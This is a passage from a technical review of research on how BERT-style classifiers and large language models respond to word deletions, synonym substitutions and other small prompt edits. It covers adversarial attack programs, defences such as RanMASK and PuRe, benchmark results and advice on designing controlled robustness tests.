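The argument fits three of the programs but not BERT-Attack, whose substitutes were fairly common words. Hauser and colleagues think BERT-Attack's loose similarity filter leaves it enough candidates to find damaging words even among those common in the classifier's training data.

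On Yelp, 75 percent of the words BERT-Attack removed were relatively more frequent in reviews with the correct label than in those with the other label, compared with 36 percent of the substitutes. Most of the substitutes were therefore more typical of the wrong label. This could mean that the classifier relies too much on single words, or that the substitutes changed the sentiment of the reviews.

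The rarity of a replacement word also only partly excuses a classifier's error. BERT was trained on billions of words before fine-tuning, so it may still have learned a word that occurs only 18 times in the news data. Real users write uncommon words too, so a classifier that fails on them has a weakness, even if more training data would fix it.

### Fragile failures

Hauser and colleagues also built a defence with two parts. In training, they added a copy of each text in which they had replaced up to 40 percent of the words, choosing those that mattered most to the classifier. At test time, they used the eight random copies described above. They also restricted BERT-Attack to substitutes with a word similarity above 0.5, which by itself cut its success rate from 79 to 21 percent on AG News and from 93 to 50 percent on Yelp. The success rates in percent were:

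| Classifier | TextFooler, AG News | BERT-Attack, AG News | TextFooler, Yelp | BERT-Attack, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 85.0 | 20.7 | 90.5 | 49.5 |
| With added training copies | 52.4 | 18.6 | 29.8 | 16.5 |
| With training copies and eight test copies | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.9 |

A simpler method, tested for comparison with the random replacements, masks 5 percent of the tokens at random. It restored the correct prediction for 63 percent of successful attacks on AG News, averaged over TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack. The individual success rates show that this figure is for the classifier with added training copies, not for an ordinary BERT.

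The same masking lowered accuracy on unedited news texts only from 94.8 to 93.7 percent, so it rarely changed correct predictions. It also corrected few ordinary errors. Correcting 63 percent of them would have raised accuracy by about 3 points, unless masking had also made a similar number of correct predictions wrong. Masking therefore reverses the errors found by the searches more often than it reverses correct predictions or ordinary errors. In most cases, the search has found a small group of misclassified texts among similar texts that the classifier gets right.

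The defence doesn't make the classifier itself robust, because the classifier still gets the edited text wrong without it. A spammer needs only one version that gets past the filter. Hauser and colleagues ran the searches against the classifier alone and applied the random copies afterwards. A search against the complete system could look for edits that survive the defence. They acknowledge this, but expect such a search to remain difficult.

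A restored prediction may be wrong. If a program changes "good" to "bad" and the defence restores the label "positive", the defence has introduced an error. Hauser and colleagues argue that 96 to 99 percent of the attacks don't preserve meaning, yet they count a return to the original label as a success. These positions are consistent only if most of the edits change the meaning of the text but not its correct label.

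### RanMASK

RanMASK, the defence developed by Zeng and colleagues, makes random masking part of the classifier, so a search has to deal with it from the start. They fine-tune the model on masked texts. To classify a new text, they make many copies with different words masked, and the most common label wins. In their example, someone has changed "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie". With two of the five words masked, the copies might get these labels:

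| Masked copy | Label |
|---|---|
| I ___ like ___ movie | positive |
| I truly ___ this ___ | negative |
| ___ truly like ___ movie | positive |
| I ___ ___ this movie | neutral |
| ___ truly like this ___ | positive |

"Positive" wins with three votes of five. In the first copy, the masks hide both edited words, so the original sentence would have given exactly the same copy and the same vote. This is the basis of a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a text has *h* words, each copy leaves *k* of them visible, and an attacker changes *d*. The chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is

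$$\Delta = 1-\binom{h-d}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}$$

Let *p* be the share of the original text's copies that get the correct label. Let Δ be the share of copies that show at least one of the attacked positions, and let β be the share of those copies that get the correct label. In the worst case, the attacker turns every correct vote among those copies into a wrong one, which leaves *p* − βΔ. If this is above 0.5, the correct label still has a majority.

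When 90 percent of the words in a 43-word news text are masked, four words stay visible. If the attacker changes five words, Δ is 0.40. Zeng and colleagues use *p* to approximate β, so with *p* = 0.90 the worst case is 0.90 − 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.54, and the prediction is safe. With six changed words, the result is 0.48, which is too low. They could certify more than half of the AG News texts against any five changes. For film-review sentences, the best result was two changes, and it required enough masking to reduce accuracy from 92 percent with lighter masking to about 83 percent.

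The approximation for β weakens the guarantee. Zeng and colleagues justify it by averaging over randomly chosen positions, but an attacker would choose the most informative words. Copies that show those words are more likely to get the correct label. The safe choice is β = 1, which gives 0.498 in the example with five changes and reduces the guarantee to four changes.

If a sentiment classifier is guaranteed to keep its label under any change of two words, the guarantee covers changing "superb" to "dreadful" as well as "film" to "movie". The classifier has to keep its old label even when two changes reverse the judgement, so it would fail a sensitivity test.

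Zeng and colleagues also attacked RanMASK on AG News, using RoBERTa as the underlying model. They tried both the vote and an average of the model's raw scores over the copies. The accuracies in percent before and after each attack were:

| Classifier | BERT-Attack, before and after | TextFooler, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 94.7, 26.7 | 93.9, 15.8 |
| RanMASK, averaged scores | 88.5, 30.0 | 89.1, 42.7 |
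| RanMASK, vote | 89.1, 41.1 | 91.2, 55.1 |

Zeng and colleagues warn that the vote, which looks better than the average, can mislead the attack's search. With light masking, nearly all copies vote the same way, so a damaging edit may not change the count, and the search gets no signal that it is closer to an error. With BERT as the underlying model and only 5 percent of the words masked, accuracy after BERT-Attack was 63.0 percent with the vote and 25.6 percent with averaged scores. Masking so few words certifies almost nothing, so the higher figure mostly reflects the missing signal. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend averaged scores for evaluating defences.

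By that standard, RanMASK with RoBERTa gained only about 3 points under BERT-Attack and lost 6 points on unedited texts. RanMASK with BERT gained more, rising from 16.3 to 38.3 percent.

### Results from 2025

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reported that RoBERTa and Flan-T5, which generates its answers as text, withstood every attack, while TextFooler succeeded on 94 percent of texts against BERT. These results can't support ranking the two models above BERT. One table bases RoBERTa's zero success rate under BERT-Attack on seven attacked texts, but the accuracy in another table implies only four. Even if all seven attacks failed, the true success rate could be as high as 35 percent. RoBERTa also had a different task from BERT, answering questions instead of judging sentiment.

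The models' accuracy before the attacks is a bigger problem. BERT scored 48 percent on a task with two labels, no better than guessing, and RoBERTa scored 35 or 20 percent depending on the table. A model that gives the same answer to every text would also have low accuracy and an attack success rate of zero. BERT-Attack had a 93 percent success rate on film-review sentences when Zeng and colleagues used it against a properly fine-tuned RoBERTa.

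Newer tests of BERT also show that the success rate depends on the program replacing the words. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), TextFooler succeeded against one fine-tuned BERT on 67 percent of texts, while A2T, another program that replaces words, succeeded against it on 25 percent.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense without Adversarial Defense*, tested a defence called PuRe on complete test sets. PuRe changes how the classifier combines the embeddings of a text's tokens. These embeddings often share one dominant direction, the first principal component, which Wang and colleagues suspect makes the classifier easier to fool. If the rows of the matrix *X* are the token embeddings and *v*₁ is a vector of length 1 in the dominant direction, PuRe removes that direction:

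$$X \leftarrow X-(Xv_1)v_1^{\top}$$

It then combines the tokens with a form of attention that has no parameters to train. Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model with these steps in place, without any edited texts. On film-review sentences, TextFooler had the following effect on BERT:

| Version | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 92.1% | 6.3% |
| Component removal only | 91.7% | 10.3% |
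| New attention step only | 92.0% | 16.1% |
| Both (PuRe) | 90.9% | 30.4% |

This is a large improvement for a loss of about 1 point on unedited texts, although TextFooler still succeeded on 67 percent. The attention step alone helped more than the component removal the method is named after.

Part of the benefit also comes from randomness, because Wang and colleagues compute the dominant direction with a fast method that uses random numbers. On MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases, accuracy after the TextFooler attack was 17.2 percent with this method, 3.9 percent with an exact calculation, and 2.3 percent for ordinary BERT. Wang and colleagues suggest that the randomness makes the classifier harder for an attacker to predict. If so, some of the gain may resemble the effect of RanMASK's vote, and an attacker's search that repeats each run and averages the results might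 undo part of it.

PuRe helped less with Qwen2.5, a newer model that predicts text from left to right. Its accuracy under attack by TextFooler rose from 5.7 to 9.1 percent, or to 13.2 percent when Wang and colleagues removed three components. They tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and attacked them with TextFooler, PWWS and a program that also misspells words, but not BERT-Attack.

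### What is left without the invalid edits

The number of failures that still count depends on whether an edit must preserve the text's meaning or only its label. If it must preserve meaning, stricter similarity filters give a rough estimate. Hauser and colleagues made TextFooler compare each edited text with the original instead of the previous version, and raised the similarity thresholds to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for texts. TextFooler then succeeded on 7.5 percent of news texts and 11.1 percent of business reviews, close to the 5 to 15 percent that Morris and colleagues found with another strict filter. Such filters accept some edits that change the meaning and reject some that preserve it, so the true share could be higher or lower.

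Far more of the failures count as genuine errors if an edit only has to preserve the label. On IMDB, BERT-Attack changed BERT's prediction for 87 percent of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly, and people still gave 85 percent of the edited reviews their original label. If both figures apply to the same kind of reviews, about 74 percent of BERT's correct predictions became genuine errors. The larger BERT correctly classified 86 percent of the reviews edited to fool the smaller one, which also suggests that most of them kept their sentiment. The share that keep their sentiment is probably smaller for short reviews, because Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people recognised the original label in only 71 percent of BERT-Attack's edits to them.

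Some of the failures would count by either standard. In one example from *BERT-ATTACK*, a reviewer complains that a BBC adaptation of *Northanger Abbey* changed the facts to make the story more "horrible". The only edit in the printed passage replaces "story" with "plot", and BERT's prediction changes from negative to positive.

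## How do large language models respond to such edits?

Six tests from 2025 and 2026 used edits related to the two methods on large language models, but none deleted words by TF-IDF score or replaced words with BERT's proposals. The closest edit to deleting low-importance words is in Brittlebench, by Romanou and colleagues, which deletes stop words. It takes them from a fixed list, so it deletes the same words whatever the text or the reference corpus. The closest edits to BERT's replacements are paraphrases and synonym swaps.

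### Stop-word deletion in Brittlebench

The October 2026 version of Brittlebench applies 15 edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover school and professional subjects (MMLU), science (ARC and GPQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), mathematics (MathQA) and logic (LogiQA). The models could write out their reasoning before choosing an option. Six of the edits work on words and spacing: typing errors, deleted stop words, merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of spaces inserted into the text. Three others are paraphrases by GPT-4o. The table gives accuracy in percent and losses in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks:

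| Model | Accuracy on unedited questions | Loss from deleting stop words | Largest loss from a word-level edit | Largest loss from a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 4.56 | 6.49 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 8.34 | 9.32 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 5.05 | 7.54 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | 5.94 | 8.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71 | 6.84 | 9.27 | 1.18 |
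| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 6.99 | 7.49 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 6.39 | 7.08 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 6.15 | 9.42 | none |

Among the word-level edits, runs of spaces lowered scores the most for Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, and typing errors did so for the other six models. These edits are fixed rather than found by an adversarial search, but they are harsh. By default, each word has a 50 percent chance of being chosen for typing errors, and each character in a chosen word has a 50 percent chance of getting one, which is more errors than most people make. Stop-word deletion is more realistic. It lowered the scores of the six open-weight models (those that anyone can download) less when the prompt included worked examples, by 3.0 to 5.7 points.

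Every model except GPT-5 lost at most about 1 point on paraphrased questions, and both Llama 3.1 models scored higher on all three kinds of paraphrase than on the originals. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may make questions easier by standardising their wording. The small losses are therefore weak evidence of how models would handle BERT's substitutes.

GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, had odd results. It scored lower on the unedited questions than the smallest Qwen model, and it lost about 4 points from almost any change to the prompt, including adding spaces around punctuation (3.68), merging words (3.78) and adding a persona (4.01). Claude lost only 0.19 points from the added spaces. GPT-5's uniform loss suggests a cause other than the particular edits, perhaps how the runs were set up. If we subtract each model's loss from punctuation spacing, GPT-5 lost 4.7 points from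 stop-word deletion and Claude lost 4.4, so they may be about equally sensitive to it. The 95 percent intervals for the largest word-level loss also overlap, at 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

Some of the loss from deleting stop words may come from damaged questions rather than a weakness in the models. The expert annotators' judgments imply that the riskiest edits removed something essential from roughly 6 percent of the questions. If Claude's accuracy on those questions fell from 79 percent to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, its overall accuracy would fall by 0.06 × 54 ≈ 3.2 points, about 70 percent of its loss from stop-word deletion. If GPT-5's figure of 0.2 percent is correct instead, damaged questions would account for only 0.1 points. The 6 percent is an average over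 four edits, so the share for stop-word deletion alone could be higher or lower.

A loss of about 21 percent, one of the paper's main figures, matches Llama 3.1 8B's loss when Romanou and colleagues put five quotation marks before and after the prompt. The figure does not measure the effect of deleting or replacing words.

Edits can also compound. In a case study with Qwen3 8B on MMLU, some pairs of edits lowered accuracy by up to about 45 points, far more than either edit did alone. Applying the same two edits in a different order changed the size of the drop.

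### Difficult questions and sensitive models

An average loss doesn't show whether a model fails on the same questions each time or on different ones. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by recording whether a model answers each version of each question correctly. If *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* is the question and *P* is the edit, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\bigr)+\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\bigr]$$

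The first term measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model. The second measures how much the model's success on a single question varies between versions. The brittleness score is the second term's share of the total.

For example, suppose two models answer ten versions of each of ten questions, and both are 80 percent accurate. The first gets the same eight questions right in every version, so all of its variance (0.16) comes from differences in difficulty between the questions, and its brittleness is 0. The second gets each question right in eight of its ten versions, so all of its variance comes from the edits, and its brittleness is 1. A user could rely on the first model's answers to those eight questions but couldn't fully rely on any answer from the second.

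The edits accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models, and for a smaller share, still above a quarter, in the two commercial models. These shares include the effects of quotation marks, personas and other edits that neither delete nor replace words, and a harsher set of edits would raise them. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so any variation between identical runs counts as sensitivity to the prompt. They therefore treat the share as an upper limit. A switch from one wrong answer to another is not counted as a change, because *Y* stays at 0.

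The edits accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, but difficulty dominated on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues think that many models have reached similar levels of competence on MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in robustness. Guessing could also increase the share of variance attributed to the edits. A model that guesses among four options on a question too hard for it will be right in about a quarter of the versions, and all of that variation counts as sensitivity to the prompt. This seems likely to explain part of the result on GPQA, whose questions are at graduate level.

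### Changes in ranking

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases. Romanou and colleagues measured the size of the changes by calculating the Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after each edit, averaged over the benchmarks. For stop-word deletion, the average was 0.80 without worked examples in the prompt and 0.93 with them. For comparison, the correlation would be 0.83 if the first model swapped places with the second, the third with the fourth, and the fifth with the sixth.

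The changes mostly disappear in the overall averages. The six models rank in the same order by average accuracy over the six benchmarks before and after stop-word deletion, with or without worked examples. The changes matter more to someone choosing a model by its score on one benchmark than to someone using a broad average. Without repeated runs on the unedited questions, we can't tell how many of the changes are chance differences between closely matched models.

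### Code and arithmetic

Brittlebench includes two benchmarks with open-ended answers, HumanEval for short programs and GSM8K for school arithmetic. Romanou and colleagues tested only Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on them, and report the word-level edits as a group, without a figure for stop words:

| Model | HumanEval, unedited and edited | GSM8K, unedited and edited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 37.2%, 0.9% | 65.1%, 50.2% |
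| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.6%, 1.8% | 53.8%, 50.5% |

The models failed almost completely on HumanEval because they copied the damage from the prompt into their programs. For instance, after an edit that splits words, a program might contain "numbe r" instead of "number" and fail to run even if its logic was right. Deleting whole words leaves no broken words to copy, which may be why Ismailov and Asanova's models could still write working programs from prompts with many words missing. The HumanEval result is therefore poor evidence of how well models understand shortened instructions.

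### Deleting content words from medical texts

Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, tested an edit closer to keyword deletion. Their "redaction" removes nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which tend to have higher TF-IDF scores than function words, but it doesn't rank them. They deleted 10, 30 or 50 percent of the words in each text and compared the effects with those of typing errors and homophones (words that sound alike, such as "heal" and "heel"). The tasks were classifying the sentiment of tweets, identifying the type of disease in medical abstracts and answering questions about medical notes. They tested a GPT model and a Llama model on all three tasks, and BlueBERT, a version of BERT that is not a large language model in the usual sense, on the two classification tasks.

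With three strengths of each edit and eight combinations of model and task, there were 24 results per edit. The changes are relative to the performance on unedited texts:

| Edit | Improved | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5 to 50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Deleting words hurt performance the most and was the only edit that ever cut it by more than half. But the comparison isn't quite fair, since Joshi and colleagues deleted up to 50 percent of the words and replaced at most 30 percent with homophones. Deletion also removes the clue to the original that a misspelled or misheard word usually leaves. A model should do worse when half of a tweet's words are missing and most of those words carried its meaning.

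Joshi and colleagues stress that performance was stable or better in 56 percent of 270 scenarios. They count each classification result four times, once each for accuracy, precision, recall and F1, which overstates the amount of evidence. By the same count, 12 of the 15 falls of more than half were in the GPT model's results, and nine of those 12 were on the sentiment task. That task has only two labels, so guessing would normally keep about half of the original accuracy or more. The GPT model may instead have declined to choose a label, since the prompt included instructions for cases where a model couldn't justify an answer. Declining would be a sensible response to an unreadable tweet, but the test would count it as an error.

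An improvement after an edit can also mislead. A model classified an abstract about gallbladder cancer as "neoplasm", the category for tumours, although its official label was "digestive system disease". When the edits altered words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model switched to the official label. Gallbladder cancer is both a tumour and a digestive disease, so both answers were reasonable. Joshi and colleagues present the edit as removing a distraction, but the model was responding to the loss of its main evidence, as it should in a sensitivity test.

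### Which part of the prompt the edit hits

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, divided prompts into a role for the model ("You are a medical expert"), the main instruction, background information, rules for the output and worked examples. They then edited one part at a time. Two of their edits resemble the methods in this report. One deleted words, but did not choose them by TF-IDF, and the other replaced words with synonyms from the NLTK toolkit instead of using BERT. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, on medical questions, translation, password strength and programming.

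They report attack success rates, but count an attack as successful whenever the output is wrong or poor, even if the model would have failed without the edit. The levels are therefore high everywhere, including in a control group that leaves all the meaningful parts alone. The averages in percent were:

| Edited part | Synonyms | Deleted words | Whole part deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 51.8 | 52.1 | 53.4 |
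| Main instruction | 59.7 | 61.3 | 84.7 |
| Background information | 55.2 | 55.5 | 61.8 |
| Output rules | 53.6 | 53.7 | 54.6 |
| Worked examples | 53.2 | 54.4 | 54.8 |
| Control | 54.7 | 54.7 | 61.4 |

Only edits to the main instruction clearly did more harm than the control, by 5.0 points when words were replaced with synonyms and 6.6 points when words were deleted. Zheng and colleagues also call the background information vulnerable, but its figures are within a point of the control's. They write that the control had the lowest rates, which these averages contradict.

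The same study uses a filter that does the opposite of an embedding filter. It keeps the least natural edits, the 20 percent that raise the prompt's perplexity most. With the filter, success rates rose for nearly every part, including the control. The unfiltered figures are a better guide to how models respond to ordinary changes.

The main instruction's vulnerability to edits matters for TF-IDF deletion because many applications use the same instruction in every prompt and change only the question. If a tester computes IDF on a collection of such prompts, every word of the instruction scores zero, so the test deletes the instruction first.

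*Think or Step-by-Step?* (Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami, 2025) tests edits to individual words in general instructions such as "Let's think step-by-step". The method is close to replacement with an embedding filter, but GPT-4 rather than BERT suggests synonyms and related words for each word. The method also tries deleting the word. It discards edited instructions with a Universal Sentence Encoder similarity of 0.30 or less, a very loose threshold, and uses GPT-4 to reject those that are ungrammatical or make no sense. About nine versions per word remain. The word's score is the average percentage of answers that differ from those to the original instruction, so for classification it is a flip rate.

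Each score below belongs to the most important word of "Let's think step-by-step", tested on GPT-4o mini:

| Task | Accuracy | Most important word | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA-RAT (algebra) | 68.3% | step-by-step | 28.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 91.6% | step-by-step | 5.8% |
| BIG-bench (reasoning) | 96.9% | think | 3.8% |

Gohari Sadr and colleagues conclude that instructions have more influence on difficult tasks. But they ran the models at a temperature of 0.5, which adds some randomness, and answers to difficult questions also vary more between identical runs. On AQUA-RAT, the top words of all five instructions they tried had flip rates between 26 and 35 percent, whether the word was "sure", "description" or "plan". Such similar rates for such different words suggest that much of the variation has little to do with the edited word. To decide which words were significant, they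 compared the edited instructions with repeated runs of the original, which is a better basis for conclusions than the flip rates.

One test of the method used 20 instructions, each written to contain one obviously decisive word, such as "Say the word green". With GPT-4o mini, the method ranked that word first in 18 of the 20. LIME, an older method that only deletes words, did so in 12. The two methods differ in other ways too, but the result fits the idea that replacing words reveals something that deletion alone misses.

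### One-token answers and free-form answers

How much an edit seems to matter also depends on how the model may answer. Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added a single word to the end of a question, for example a polite word, an insult or an unrelated word such as "banana". This neither deletes nor replaces anything, so it is the least similar of these edits to the two methods. They used 900 questions from ARC, GSM8K and MMLU. In the main experiment the models had to answer in one token, and in a second experiment they could answer freely. An unrelated word cost the models the following number of percentage points, with an asterisk for statistically significant losses:

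| Model | One-token answer | Free-form answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 4.4* | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2* | 1.7* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.7* | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5* | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.4* | 3.9* |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.6* | 0.8 |

The average loss fell from 5.9 points to 1.5, and the number of significant losses fell from six to two. Qwen2.5 7B was the exception, with about the same loss in both experiments. Losses may be larger with one-token answers because the odd word comes right before the only token the model is allowed to produce. If that token is a response to "banana", the model cannot give the answer.

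Tests that force a one-token answer therefore probably overstate how often an edit would lead to a wrong answer in conversation. Their results still apply to software that reads a single label from the model, and a fine-tuned classifier can't give a longer answer anyway. But the one-token limit can't explain the losses in Brittlebench, where the models could reason before answering.

Romanou and colleagues also tested directly whether reasoning helps. They compared Claude Opus 4.5 with and without chain-of-thought, a prompt that makes the model reason step by step, on questions with typing errors, deleted stop words or runs of spaces. Accuracy fell by 2.38 points with chain-of-thought (from 93.02 to 90.64 percent) and by 2.79 points without it (from 92.00 to 89.21 percent), so reasoning prevented about 15 percent of the loss. (The paper gives 17 percent, which is the difference divided by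 the smaller loss.) The benefit is statistically significant but small. If the runs without chain-of-thought used Brittlebench's standard prompt, which already permits some reasoning, the comparison may understate the benefit.

Both losses are about half of the 5.1 points that Claude lost on average under the same three edits in the main results. This may be partly because the chain-of-thought analysis leaves out questions for which the program couldn't find an answer in the model's output. If so, some of the loss in the main results came from answers in the wrong format rather than wrong answers.

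Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only when the edit hasn't damaged the reasoning. GPT-5 graded the quality of Claude's reasoning from 0 to 100, and the grades were 2 to 3 points lower for edited questions. Reasoning that led to correct answers also got higher grades. This second finding is weak support, because the grading prompt included the correct answer. Although the prompt told GPT-5 to ignore whether Claude was right, a model that has been given the answer is likely to assign higher grades to reasoning that leads to it.

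Free-form answers helped substantially in one study, while reasoning helped only slightly in the other. These results are compatible because the edits differ. An unrelated extra word adds nothing to the question, so a model with room to reason can ignore it. Deleting a word may remove information, which reasoning can recover only if the rest of the text implies it.

### Repairing instructions with a masked language model

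Researchers can also use a masked language model to try to undo an edit. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of repairing damaged instructions for three classification tasks. To damage the instructions, the researchers used an adversarial search for the most harmful edits, either word swaps by TextFooler or misspellings by DeepWordBug. The search never changed stop words or label names. The study tested Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, both much weaker than current models.

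The repair with a masked language model works as follows:

1. Delete each word of the damaged instruction in turn, except stop words and labels, and measure how the perplexity changes. Use the changes to rank the words by importance.
2. Mask the highest-ranked word and let DistilRoBERTa, a small relative of BERT, propose five words for the gap.
3. Keep the five versions of the instruction with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2.
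4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next word in the ranking, up to ten words in all, and use the version with the lowest perplexity.

In the simplest alternative, the large language model repairs its own instruction. The tester shows it three examples of damaged and original instructions and asks for the undamaged text. Agrawal and colleagues also let the model repeat the repair up to five times, and fine-tuned a version on 2,882 damaged and undamaged texts. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that the damaged instructions cost after each kind of repair:

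| Repair | Word swaps | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 7.7% |
| Masked language model | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| Large language model, once | 13.0% | 1.6% |
| Large language model, repeated | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| Fine-tuned large language model, repeated | 7.2% | 3.0% |

Repairing the instructions with the masked language model increased the damage, while repairing them with the large language model removed most of the damage from misspellings and some from word swaps. The large language model had an advantage in this comparison because it had examples of the task. But the masked language model's failure is unsurprising, because its repairs are chosen only for fluency, and a fluent instruction can easily differ in meaning from the original.

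This would also explain why the masked language model did more harm to misspelled instructions than to those with swapped words. In one example, DeepWordBug changed "Evaluate the sentiment" to "Evaluane the sentiment". People and large language models can guess the original word from "Evaluane", but the masked language model has to fill the gap without seeing the misspelled word.

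## How should a test that uses both methods be designed and read?

A tester who combines TF-IDF with a masked language model has to make several choices that can change the result. The number of changed outputs also means little without something to compare it with. A workable procedure is:

1. Decide whether the test is for invariance or sensitivity, and write down how the output should respond to the edit.
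2. Fix the reference corpus and TF-IDF formula, the share of words to edit, the masked language model and the similarity threshold.
3. For an invariance test, list the words that no edit may touch.
4. Make the edited texts and the control versions without running the tested model.
5. Have people check a sample of the edited texts without seeing any of the model's outputs.
6. Run the model on the original texts at least twice, and on every edited and control version.
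7. Record each item's output before and after the edit, whether it was correct, and the confidence if the model provides it.
8. Have people check every item that changed between right and wrong, and a random sample of the rest.

The tester should finish the first four steps before seeing any results. Trying many combinations of settings and reporting only the most damaging one would turn the test into a small adversarial search. It could also produce a false alarm. If the edits have no effect on a model and the tester runs 20 independent trials, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

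### How much to edit and what to protect

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on French texts with missing apostrophes, missing accents or typing errors. Each text had a light and a heavy version, and the heavy version kept all the light edits and added more. A difference in results between the two versions therefore can't come from swapping one set of edits for another. TF-IDF deletion keeps the earlier edits automatically, since the lowest-ranked 10 percent of words include the lowest-ranked 5 percent. With BERT replacements, the tester has to carry the substitutes over from the light version, because BERT may propose different ones when more of the text has changed.

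Testing at one rate can also miss the point at which a model starts to fail. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy barely moved until about 12 percent of words contained a typing error, and then fell steeply. They also dropped every second function word from questions, and average accuracy changed by at most 0.7 points on any of six benchmarks. In Brittlebench, deleting stop words lowered models' scores by between 4.6 and 8.3 points. The two tests also differ in their models, tasks and word lists, but a report that says only "we removed function words" could describe either one.

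The protected list for an invariance test should include numbers as well as negations and relational words such as "before" and "than". Numbers need protection mainly from BERT, which can easily replace "20" with "30" in a sentence about a price, and a similarity filter may well accept the change. Yu and colleagues protected numbers and, in a task about what a given word means in context, that word too.

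An invariance test with a protected list leaves negations and numbers unchanged, so it doesn't measure how the model handles them. A sensitivity test can edit these words on purpose. For example, *NumPert* (2025) changes numbers so that true claims become false, and measures whether fact-checking models judge the changed claims correctly. A tester who needs this information should run both tests.

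### Controls

Each control differs from the main test in one respect:

| Control | Compare it with | The difference reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text, run again | Any edited version | Whatever exceeds the model's own variation |
| Random words deleted | Low- or high-ranked words deleted | Selection by TF-IDF |
| Random words replaced by BERT | Unchanged text, run again | BERT's substitutes |
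| Random words replaced by BERT | Low- or high-ranked words replaced by BERT | Selection by TF-IDF |

Suppose deleting the lowest-ranked fifth of the words changes 12 percent of a model's outputs, deleting the same number of random words changes 20 percent, and rerunning the original texts changes 7 percent. The words that TF-IDF ranked lowest then affect the outputs less than random words do. More than half of the 12 percent may be due to variation between runs rather than the deletions.

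A repeat rate of 7 percent is realistic. When Hu and colleagues ran unchanged questions twice, 7.5 percent of the answers differed, even though the models always chose the most probable token. They attribute this to padded batches and small differences in the order of calculations. Repeated runs are therefore needed even at temperature zero.

The random controls have to follow the same protected list as the main test. Otherwise random deletion will sometimes remove "not" while TF-IDF deletion never does, and the effect of the list will be mistaken for an effect of the ranking. Several random draws per text are better than one, because a single draw may remove or miss the decisive word by chance.

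If possible, random deletion should also remove the same share of tokens as the main test, not just the same number of words. Across 18 kinds of edit, Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between the share of a question's tokens that survived and the change in accuracy. The share of new tokens was a much weaker predictor. Matching the number of changed characters would not be enough. With 15.7 percent of characters changed, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by 2.4.

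The comparison may give a different result at another rate. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) deletes words by different rules, keeps the same share of text under each, and has a large language model restore the original. A rule based on entropy did slightly better than one based on word frequency when at least half of the text remained, but the two did equally well when only a tenth remained.

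### *Compared to What?*

A model might react just as much to any rewording, and random deletion and repeated runs don't rule this out. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in studies of bias. Such a study might change a patient's gender in a prompt and attribute any change in the answer to gender, when the model may be reacting to the change in wording.

One experiment used 919 medical exam questions for which the patient's gender should not matter. Swapping the gender changed 14.9 percent of the answers of a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 7.4 and 6.0 percent, and the difference was significant. This is some evidence that gender affected the larger model's answers, but a harmless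 rewording would probably have caused most of the changes too.

To make a fair comparison, Yang and colleagues matched each paraphrase to the edit it was compared with:

1. Measure the share of tokens that the edit changes.
2. Ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes the same share.
3. Measure the result, report it back to GPT-5.2 and try again, up to 50 times, until the share is within 0.5 percentage points.
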